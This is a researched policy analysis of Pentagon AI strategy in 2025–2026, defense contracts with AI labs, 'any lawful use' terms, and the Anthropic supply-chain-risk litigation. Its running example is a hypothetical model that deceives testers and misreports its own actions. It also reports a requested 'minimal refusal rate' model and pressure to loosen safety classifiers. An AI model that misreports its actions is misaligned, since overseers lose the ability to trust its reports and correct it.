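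The phrase "AI arms race" appears once in the memorandum, in a passage on system design. Hegseth wanted program managers to build systems whose components can be replaced at "commercial velocity", with interfaces open enough for outside companies to connect their own products without help from the main contractor. If the department achieves this, it can replace one company's model with another's, so it would depend less on any lab that stops development and suffer less damage if a lab withdraws its service.

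### "Imperfect alignment"

In the strategy's most quoted sentence, under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth asks the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In his speech three days later, he said that the risks to national security of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to an NPR report published by KJZZ as *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*.

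Hegseth did not define alignment. In AI research, alignment means making a model's goals and behavior match what its makers intend, so a model that misreports its own actions is clearly misaligned. In an office, it can also mean getting every department to agree, and Hegseth complained in the same speech about "staffing and committee cycles" that last months or years. The technical meaning seems more likely in a memorandum about AI models, but the bureaucratic one is possible.

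On either reading, the sentence is about how fast the Pentagon puts AI into use. It sits between an instruction to measure "cycle time and adoption rates" and an order to track how quickly the seven projects deploy their systems. Hegseth was accepting a risk on behalf of the armed forces, not telling researchers at a private company what risks to take in training.

The sentence still weakens our lab's position if the military is using its current model. Suppose the lab told the Pentagon that the model sometimes gives false accounts of its work, and asked to withdraw it for repairs. A commander could cite Hegseth's memorandum and reply that an imperfectly aligned model today was better than no model for two months. The lab's best response would be that the memorandum compares two risks in general and cannot settle a case in which someone has found a specific defect.

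Hegseth also changed what the department meant by "responsible AI". The Pentagon's earlier responsible AI strategy had argued that responsible practices reduce hesitancy and enable the military "to move faster", a view Department of Defense officials shared with Jake Sullivan. The January memorandum's section on the term, headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", contains no instruction on testing or human oversight. It bans models with ideological "tuning" and targets use restrictions by calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The next section covers how that language works in contracts.

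A "Barrier Removal Board", meeting monthly under Emil Michael, could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the areas where blockers had to be removed, which could mean faster testing or less of it. In his speech he said that barriers in testing, contracting and data sharing now counted as "operational risks", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Biden's framework had also allowed waivers, but under stricter conditions.

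### How the three texts compare

| | 2024 memorandum | Action Plan (July 2025) | Pentagon strategy (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why speed matters | A government that adopts AI slowly could lose ground to rivals | The country is in a race for global dominance | The military that learns and fields AI fastest wins |
| Who judges safety | The AI Safety Institute advises on public risk, and each agency judges its own uses | CAISI evaluates security risks, and the developer decides on release | The Pentagon, whose board can waive non-statutory rules |
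| What testing is for | Warning the developer and the White House before release | Learning what adversaries may soon have, and making AI reliable enough to use | Getting systems into use quickly |
| A company's decision to stop | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

As the last row shows, neither Biden's memorandum nor Hegseth's mentions a pause, although the two administrations disagreed about much else. The omission is a little more significant in Hegseth's, because by January 2026 a pause had been publicly debated for almost three years. The most likely explanation is still that he was writing to his own department about a technology he expected companies to keep improving.

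### Do the texts leave room for a pause?

One interpretation is that the two documents leave no room for a pause. If winning is non-negotiable and speed decides who wins, a company that stops helps the other side, whatever its reasons. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, a commentary from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's university, described the January strategy as making AI "a central pillar of national power". An official who believes that will not readily accept the country's most capable lab stopping for a year because its researchers are worried. Hegseth also told his staff to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war", and governments at war have often told companies what to make.

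On the other interpretation, the texts govern the government's own adoption of AI and leave private research alone. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) labels the plan as applying primarily to the government and not the private sector, and nearly all its recommendations name a department or agency to carry them out. The blockers that Hegseth listed, such as security approvals, contracting and hiring, are all inside the Pentagon. Where strategies of this kind were compulsory, they bound officials. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Troy Meink, the Air Force secretary, told the leaders of his own department that carrying it out was "not optional".

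Even the talk of speed mostly assumes that companies set the pace. In the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, Michael promised that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry". He plainly did not have a slowdown in mind, but a slower industry would be easier to match. He was describing a customer trying to keep up with its suppliers rather than an agency directing their research.

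The second interpretation better fits a training pause or a release hold by one company. The first gains strength when several leading labs stop together, because that threatens the goal of dominance and leaves the Pentagon with nowhere else to buy. The first also fits service withdrawals and use restrictions, where the Pentagon's instructions do apply to company decisions. In those cases, the government offers contracts to companies that accept its terms and withholds them from companies that do not. The Action Plan had already proposed this approach to political bias, recommending that the government contract only with developers whose models are objective. The texts therefore offer considerable support for pressuring a company but very little for overriding its decisions.

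This emphasis on speed outlasted the alarm over AI that grew during 2026. A press release in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) from around October described a new Pentagon Super Intelligence Office, whose mission was to enable an "SI-First" military and put tools in troops' hands "at speed and scale". Existing programs would continue "uninterrupted under the new banner".

### How the Pentagon treats its own safety guidance

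The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 14 October 2026 on how well the Pentagon follows its own guidance on responsible AI. The department set out that guidance in 2021 as six tenets, which cover governance, the trust of the troops who use a system, how the department develops and buys AI, the checking of requirements, cooperation with partners and staff training. A later strategy turned the tenets into 64 efforts. As of April 2026, 29 were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

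GAO also looked at 10 of more than 300 projects that use AI, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance, and questioned an official on each. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment. Four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, KJZZ reported.

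These numbers are small and come from officials describing their own work, and the 10 projects may not be typical. Most of the teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Careful teams are also supposed to identify risks. The answer about monitoring is the most worrying, because a model can pass its tests and then behave differently in use, and a project could easily miss the change if its own official does not know who will monitor the model.

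No one broke a rule, either. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the tenets come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction", although people who build AI at the Pentagon understood them to be important. Hegseth's strategy is also a memorandum, but it has deadlines, named officials and monthly progress reports, so officials with limited time will usually put it ahead of the tenets.

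The Responsible AI Division, the office responsible for the tenets, has had little capacity to check anything. In February 2026 it had filled three of its 10 authorized posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The council through which the military's branches share advice on responsible AI stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed only in August 2025. Officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during that gap that more collaboration could have eased.

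Hegseth's strategy is only partly to blame for this. The council stopped meeting more than a year before he issued it, apparently while Biden was still president, and officials said the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. The strategy raised the demand for speed while the division stayed short of staff. The restructuring also put the AI office under Michael, who runs the Barrier Removal Board, so the official who can waive safety requirements now oversees the people who promote them.

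ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports GAO's warning that the staffing gap and the council's lack of a charter could slow efforts to field AI quickly. The warning follows the older Pentagon argument that responsible practice saves time, and was not a call to slow down. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staffing, but had carried out neither by 22 October.

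For a lab considering a pause, the staffing may matter more than the survey. The same small division also leads the Pentagon's red-teaming of frontier models, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's biography of the division's chief, Matthew Kuan Johnson. If our lab reported that its current model was deceiving users, Johnson's division would be the natural group to check the claim, and its handful of people would have to do so while the department continued deployment. The Pentagon could ask CAISI for help or take the lab's word. But an official who wanted to keep the model running could truthfully say that nobody in the department had confirmed the problem.

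## What the defense agreements with AI labs require

A lab that sells its model to the military takes on obligations that could limit its freedom to stop work, whatever officials think about pauses in general. Since June 2025 the Defense Department has paid AI companies to build prototypes, opened GenAI.mil to its staff, and made agreements to run commercial models on its classified networks. The published terms deal mostly with what the military may do with a model and contain very little about what happens if the company switches it off.

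### The agreements, and how much of them is public

OpenAI won the first prototype agreement in June 2025, and Anthropic, Google and xAI won theirs in July. All four are "other transaction agreements", a kind of contract that Congress exempted from most procurement rules so that the military could work more easily with companies outside the defense industry. Each is worth up to $200 million, according to the announcement by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025).

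A ceiling is the most the government may pay, and it had committed much less. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement database entry, lists about $2 million committed to OpenAI by the end of March 2026, or 1% of the ceiling. HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* lists the same amount for Anthropic as of August 2025. Both agreements run until mid-2027. These records might not include payments for classified work, but based on the public figures, neither company had much revenue at stake.

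GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini as its first model. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined only on 31 August 2026 (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had planned to add Anthropic's Claude too, until the two sides fell out over contract terms. The platform handles sensitive but not classified data.

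xAI and OpenAI both made deals for classified networks in February 2026. On 1 May, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, according to its *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. Early reports counted seven companies because Oracle joined a few hours later. Some of the eight were still finalizing details that day, and the announcements did not include prices or start dates, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

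| Agreement | Date | Companies | Type and value | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes | June and July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI | Two-year prototype agreements, up to $200 million each | Redacted contract papers |
| GenAI.mil | December 2025 (Google), August 2026 (OpenAI, xAI) | Google, OpenAI, xAI | Access to models for unclassified work | Press releases and news reports |
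| First classified deals | February 2026 | OpenAI, xAI | OpenAI amended its prototype agreement | OpenAI's own excerpts and a redacted amendment; only news reports for xAI |
| Wider classified deals | 1 May 2026 | The eight companies above | No value announced | Press release |

Most of the contract language that is public was released because of a lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted, that the site obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They cover the four prototype agreements and some later amendments, including OpenAI's classified one. As of September, the government had not handed over the equivalent classified documents for the other companies.

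Congress has also had little success getting details. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Hegseth that the department had disclosed only that the May agreements allow "lawful operational use". Warren (2026) asked for the full text and whether the terms were the same for all eight companies. Until the department publicly answers the second question, it remains unclear whether the other companies' terms match OpenAI's.

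### What the government buys

Under the 2025 agreements, the companies give the Pentagon access to their best language models and build prototypes with them, for uses ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". The AI office wanted agents that could do parts of the military's work. Anthropic said it would contribute its technical expertise and products such as Claude Gov, an existing version of its model for government customers.

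All four companies also sell the Pentagon advice. They agreed to brief officials on how their models perform and where the technology is heading, comment on the Pentagon's plans for adopting AI, and join it in tabletop exercises. In return, they could receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats. In the 27 February amendment, OpenAI also agreed to embed engineers with the military, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in each region.

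Nothing in the published terms requires a company to train a more capable model or to release one by a certain date. The closest passages concern adapting models. The Pentagon hoped the exchange of expertise would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models", and one version of OpenAI's contract lists the testing and refinement of "Mission Models", OpenAI models designed for national security. A company could do all of this with the models it already has. The government blacked out the descriptions of work it added later, so some redacted passage may go further.

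The companies agreed to provide "risk forecasting", which includes helping the Pentagon understand the risks of their next models. The lab in the running example, having just caught its unfinished model deceiving testers, would have such a risk to report, so the Pentagon might learn of the problem before the public did.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. Her objection is strongest when a company says its model is safe. A lab that stops training acts against its own interests, which makes its warning more believable, although an official who shares Sacks's suspicions might still think the lab is exaggerating to slow down its rivals.

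### How "any lawful use" works

A usage policy lists what a company's customers may not do with its model. The company can cut off customers who break the policy, train the model to refuse certain requests, and run classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block forbidden uses. For example, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes.

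An "any lawful use" clause lets the military use the model for any legal purpose. It overrides any company policy that forbids a legal use, so the company can no longer treat that use as a breach. The remaining limit is the law, and the department's own lawyers decide first what it permits. A company that disagreed would have to object, sue or try to end the contract, and on a classified network it might never learn how the military was using its model.

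The clause does not change the model, which may still refuse requests. To get the full benefit, the military also needs the company to loosen the model's training or filters. This seems to be why the Pentagon asked OpenAI for Mission Models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) found the phrase in one of the released documents. OpenAI says that the department proposed the phrase in a draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but retracted this within hours, and the Pentagon now denies that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the pages were marked as drafts.

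The clause could also override a company's technical judgment. When OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses". *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that this meant the company could not restrict uses it found unacceptable "either for moral or technical reasons". Under such a clause, a lab that thought its model too unreliable for a task could warn the Pentagon but could not forbid the use.

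The government argues that the clause is justified because elected officials, not company executives, should decide how the military fights. Some critics partly agree. Khlaaf, who is worried about the removal of safeguards, also called it worrying that private corporations make decisions in warfare that are a state's responsibility. Opponents of the clause argue that the law leaves a great deal open. Warren pointed out that no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons and that the department buys large commercial datasets containing Americans' personal information. On those subjects, "lawful" use may include much of what a cautious company would want to prevent.

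### What OpenAI says its contract still forbids

OpenAI has published more of its terms than any other supplier. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes a clause that allows use "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The company says three uses remain off limits: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring.

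The quoted clauses are narrower than that summary. The weapons clause applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the department can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen it. But the published excerpt gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The surveillance clause was also weak at first. After a public backlash, OpenAI announced stronger language on 2 March that bars intentional domestic surveillance, including through commercially acquired data. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the parties had agreed to the new language but had not formally signed it by the next day.

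OpenAI's stronger protection is its practical control over the models, which run only in the cloud, not on drones or other devices in the field. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack (the classifiers and other safeguards it runs around the model), and its cleared staff work with the military. If this is accurate, the company could itself block a forbidden use without first proving that the Pentagon had broken the contract.

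On 8 July 2026 the company added a set of general principles, and OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) says that they cover its existing Pentagon work. Under the OpenAI principles, the company will not support:

- mass domestic surveillance
- high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without appropriate human judgment and accountability
- uses that evade legal obligations or oversight

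They do not require a human to approve every action a weapon takes, and they allow work on targeting after closer review. In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still described them as OpenAI's limits.

The principles would allow OpenAI to "narrow, suspend, or end a partnership" after "sustained or systemic misalignment with a partner". That describes a government that misuses the technology. For a model that misbehaves, the nearest principle is that AI in high-consequence settings must be "reliable enough for the purpose". Our lab could use similar language to explain a withdrawal, but a company's own principles do not change a contract it has already signed.

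### Terms on stopping

For a company considering withdrawing its service, the important terms would be how much notice it must give, whether it must keep an agreed version running, who approves updates, and what the government can claim if the service stops. No public text covers notice, keeping a version in service, or the government's remedies for any of the companies. Ordinary federal contracts include standard clauses on default and termination, but these do not apply automatically to other transaction agreements, so the missing terms cannot be inferred from them.

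OpenAI says that it can run and update its classifiers, and that it could terminate the contract if the government violated the terms. It does not mention a right to terminate if it loses confidence in its own model. The 27 February amendment has a section called "System Oversight", which might settle some of these questions about updates and termination, but the government redacted all of it.

These terms predate Trump's June 2026 memorandum, which bars companies from disabling military AI. A company's full discretion over its safety stack is hard to reconcile with that rule, because a strict enough classifier can disable a model for a given task. The department may have renegotiated the terms since then, but neither side has said so.

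Anthropic's departure is the only example of how a supplier might leave. The company offered to keep its models available for as long as needed to avoid disrupting military missions, and Hegseth allowed up to six months for the transition, TechInformed reported. Anthropic made the offer during a dispute, so the offer is not evidence of what the contract required. It suggests, however, that a lab could withdraw gradually, which might satisfy a commander better than any legal argument would.

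### Which kinds of stop could breach an agreement

A lab that paused training of its next model would probably not breach its defense agreement, since the published terms concern models that already exist. But if the pause also stopped the lab from refining a military version of its current model, it could miss a promised delivery. The lab could avoid this by exempting that work, unless the deception that prompted the pause also affected the current model.

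A release hold looks nearly as safe. No published term gives the Pentagon a right to a model that the company has not released, and Hegseth's 30-day deadline does not create one. An official could argue that access to a company's "best" models includes a finished but unreleased one, but "best" is The Intercept's description of the deal, and the exact wording could decide the matter. The Pentagon has a better argument for being told what the held model can do, because the deal includes briefings on model performance.

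Of the ways a lab could pause, withdrawing a service is the most likely to breach an agreement. A court might find a breach even if the contract had no clause on continuity, because permission to use a model for all lawful purposes is of no use if the company can remove the model at will. If the contract resembled OpenAI's, the lab could cite its reference to "well-established safety and oversight protocols". For weapons, it could also cite the published excerpt's requirement that autonomous and semi-autonomous systems be rigorously tested before deployment to ensure that they "perform as intended". A model that misreports its own actions would be unlikely to meet that standard. The requirement covers only those systems, however, so it would not help the lab justify withdrawing a chatbot that drafts travel forms.

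A lab that finds a defect might prefer to restrict how the model is used, perhaps by tightening its filters so that the model no longer helps choose targets. Its right to do so may depend on its contract. Under a plain "any lawful use" clause, the restriction would be a breach, because choosing targets is lawful. Under OpenAI's classified terms, as the company describes them, the change might fall within its control of the safety stack.

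### How hard a supplier would be to replace

The Pentagon's use of AI grew quickly. Stanley, its chief digital official, estimated that "maybe 80,000" people across the department used AI before GenAI.mil, according to MeriTalk. More than 1.3 million had used the platform by 1 May 2026, and almost 1.7 million by early July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The September figure of about 2 million weekly users is at most about two-thirds of the more than 3 million people with access.

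These numbers measure how widely people use the platform, not how much harm a stop would do. The Pentagon said that ChatGPT on GenAI.mil would support document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Losing it would frustrate many users and delay much of that work. A classified model with far fewer users could matter more if commanders relied on it during an operation. The department has not published user numbers for its classified networks.

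Until 31 August 2026, GenAI.mil depended heavily on Google because neither ChatGPT nor Grok had joined. Now, if one supplier stopped, two others could take over. On classified networks, the Pentagon has fewer alternatives than the list of eight companies suggests. Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies, Oracle is mainly a cloud and database company, and Reflection had not publicly released any model when Warren wrote in July. That leaves Google, OpenAI and SpaceX as the main suppliers of leading proprietary models, and the Pentagon could probably replace any one of them with either of the other two.

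Michael also wanted some suppliers to provide open models. Once the department has a copy of an open model's weights, the maker cannot switch the model off, which protects the military against a withdrawal of service better than a second contract does. But the open model may be less capable than the one it replaces.

Replacing an AI model takes time, even with a willing supplier. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, but the Pentagon didn't launch it there until more than six months later. Moving classified work away from Anthropic took about as long. If our lab gave a month's notice, the Pentagon would probably face a gap unless a competitor's model was already running on the same network.

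Having several suppliers would help the Pentagon less if they all slowed together. In September 2026 Altman and Musk, whose companies are two of the three main suppliers, backed calls to slow the development of advanced AI. If both companies stopped training, the Pentagon would have to look to Google for a better proprietary model, and Google might stop too.

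## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is the only defense supplier known to have refused the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms, and the government responded by doing much more than ending its contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the most detailed public record of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon under a different statute.

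### The two uses Anthropic refused

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

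The Pentagon did not at first treat these limits as a danger. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the department signed the July 2025 prototype agreement while the limits were in force. The disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, traded emails and draft contract language from early December to early March. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two limits.

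On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the harm a mistake would cause. On surveillance, it argued mainly that AI makes possible monitoring that existing law was not written to address, though it also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The weapons argument resembles the one our lab would give after catching its model deceiving people. The surveillance argument is largely a judgment about what the law should forbid, and officials could more easily dismiss it as politics.

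### The ultimatum of 24 February

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies, or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

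Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* first reported the ultimatum, citing unnamed officials and other sources. Before the meeting, one defense official said the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now". Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems.

Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. But they could be consistent, because a department can depend on a product and distrust its maker, and would then want either control of the product or a way to do without it. Still, according to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth said nothing at the meeting about Claude being unsafe or open to tampering. The threats look more like bargaining than the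 result of a risk assessment.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that he believed deeply in using AI to defend the United States, and that Anthropic had been the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's complaint that the Pentagon's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on the two uses. The Pentagon's public replies were personal, and one called Amodei a liar with a "God complex".

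### The break with Anthropic

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company.

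Both men also wanted the service to continue during those six months. Trump warned that if the company was not helpful during the phase-out, he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency" to make it comply, with civil and criminal consequences. Amodei had already offered several times to help the department move to another vendor, so it is not known whether Trump would have carried out the threat.

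Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on the risk, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth's announcement. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received a letter about it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and told him the two sides were "very close". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and extended the ban to contractors' work for the department.

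The financial threat to Anthropic came mostly from other customers, because the government had committed so little to its prototype agreement. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. These are Anthropic's own estimates, and Lin blocked the measures after four weeks, so the cost of a long ban is unknown. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring, but that was after Lin blocked the measures.

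### What a supply chain risk designation does

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and the differences between them decided the litigation.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The 2011 defense authorization act | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
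| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in San Francisco | US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Designation unlawful (27 August 2026) | Designation lawful (25 September 2026) |

Congress wrote the older law because it feared that a globalized technology industry left military networks open to attack. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the threat as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". A supplier cannot contest the finding in advance. Lin thought Congress had accepted this because most hostile actors are foreign and lack due process rights. Anthropic, by contrast, is an American company that the Pentagon had cleared for secret work.

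The older law lets the secretary keep a supplier out of the military's national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons. It does not let him exclude the supplier from other agencies, or order defense contractors to stop doing unrelated business with it. Hegseth's post had given contractors that order. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that he had no statutory basis for it, but he never withdrew the post.

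The surviving ban is narrower and only bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the Defense Department. A company that writes logistics software for the Army and accounting software for banks could still use Claude on the accounting software. The ban still burdens such a contractor, which has to keep the two kinds of work separate and be able to prove it.

### The case each side made

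The Pentagon's central argument was about control of military operations, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over them. Michael argued in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation if it felt the military had crossed the company's red lines. He wrote that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

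Michael gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law and had taken the dispute to the press. By his account, its leaders had also proposed in December that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but a commander would reasonably object to phoning a vendor during an operation. Michael also wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. Axios identified the operation as the raid in which US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Amodei denied that the company had raised any concerns and told the department that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

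Anthropic answered the technical claim with sworn statements, which the government did not rebut. Once a Claude model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot view the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. A new version has to replace the old one completely, and the department and its cloud providers test each version before they approve it. The government then stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that the company might deliver a future version with hidden changes. Lin replied that many technology vendors could do the same, so Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

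The Pentagon's better argument, which does not depend on sabotage, is that a military planner needs to know in advance that a tool will perform every lawful task, and a supplier's limits make that uncertain. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty. Anthropic's best reply is that it had put both limits in writing and that they had never stopped a mission. Neither Lin nor Anthropic disputed the department's right to buy from somebody else if it disliked the limits, but they objected to the accompanying penalties.

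### How the courts ruled

Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers by ordinary means. The Pentagon's technology chief said the ban still stood, according to Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands* (2026). He was largely right about the department's own systems, because the designation under the 2018 law was before the other court.

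On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend that designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict". Courts would probably be just as reluctant to intervene for a lab that defied the Pentagon in wartime, at least at the emergency stage.

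In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also held that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the older law's definition, which covers covert attacks by an adversary, not an open disagreement over contract terms. The department had also skipped its own safeguards. Michael had assessed the risk while he was negotiating the contract, although the regulations assign that assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. The notices to Congress omitted the discussion of less drastic measures that the law requires. Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

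The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for it. Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and the majority held that this training could count as "manipulating" the product's design and operation, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

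Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a supplier that is "honest and upfront" about enforcing its restrictions does not become a supply chain risk under the 2018 law, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

The majority saw no conflict with Lin's reading of the older law, which has different wording. But it also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, and on those points the two courts' rulings are hard to reconcile. The courts also emphasized different facts. Lin described the military usage policy as purely contractual, a limit that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the majority focused on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into its models. Both descriptions can be true, because training can make a model refuse some uses and a contract can forbid uses that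 the model would still perform. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had objected to both kinds of limit.

The case was still open in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold in another appeals court until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude, but the rest of the government may use it.

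### Agencies that kept working with Anthropic

Most agencies obeyed Trump's order quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on the day of his post, and the Treasury, the State Department and Homeland Security began cutting ties within days. At least three agencies named in the lawsuit, including the Federal Reserve Board and the Social Security Administration, took no part in carrying out the order.

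The government's position became less uniform in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos and offered it first for defensive cybersecurity work. On 17 April Amodei discussed "opportunities for collaboration" with senior White House officials. Around the same time, according to news reports, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some access to Anthropic's services weeks before.

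The report about the NSA is the most telling, because the NSA belongs to the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. However, it is press reporting that Lin cited from the case file, not official confirmation. The department may have made an exception, or the agency may have been testing the model to learn what an adversary could do with it. The civilian agencies' involvement is easier to explain, because Lin's March order had lifted Trump's ban on them. Still, the government gave her no evidence explaining why it would collaborate on such work with a company it called an intolerable danger.

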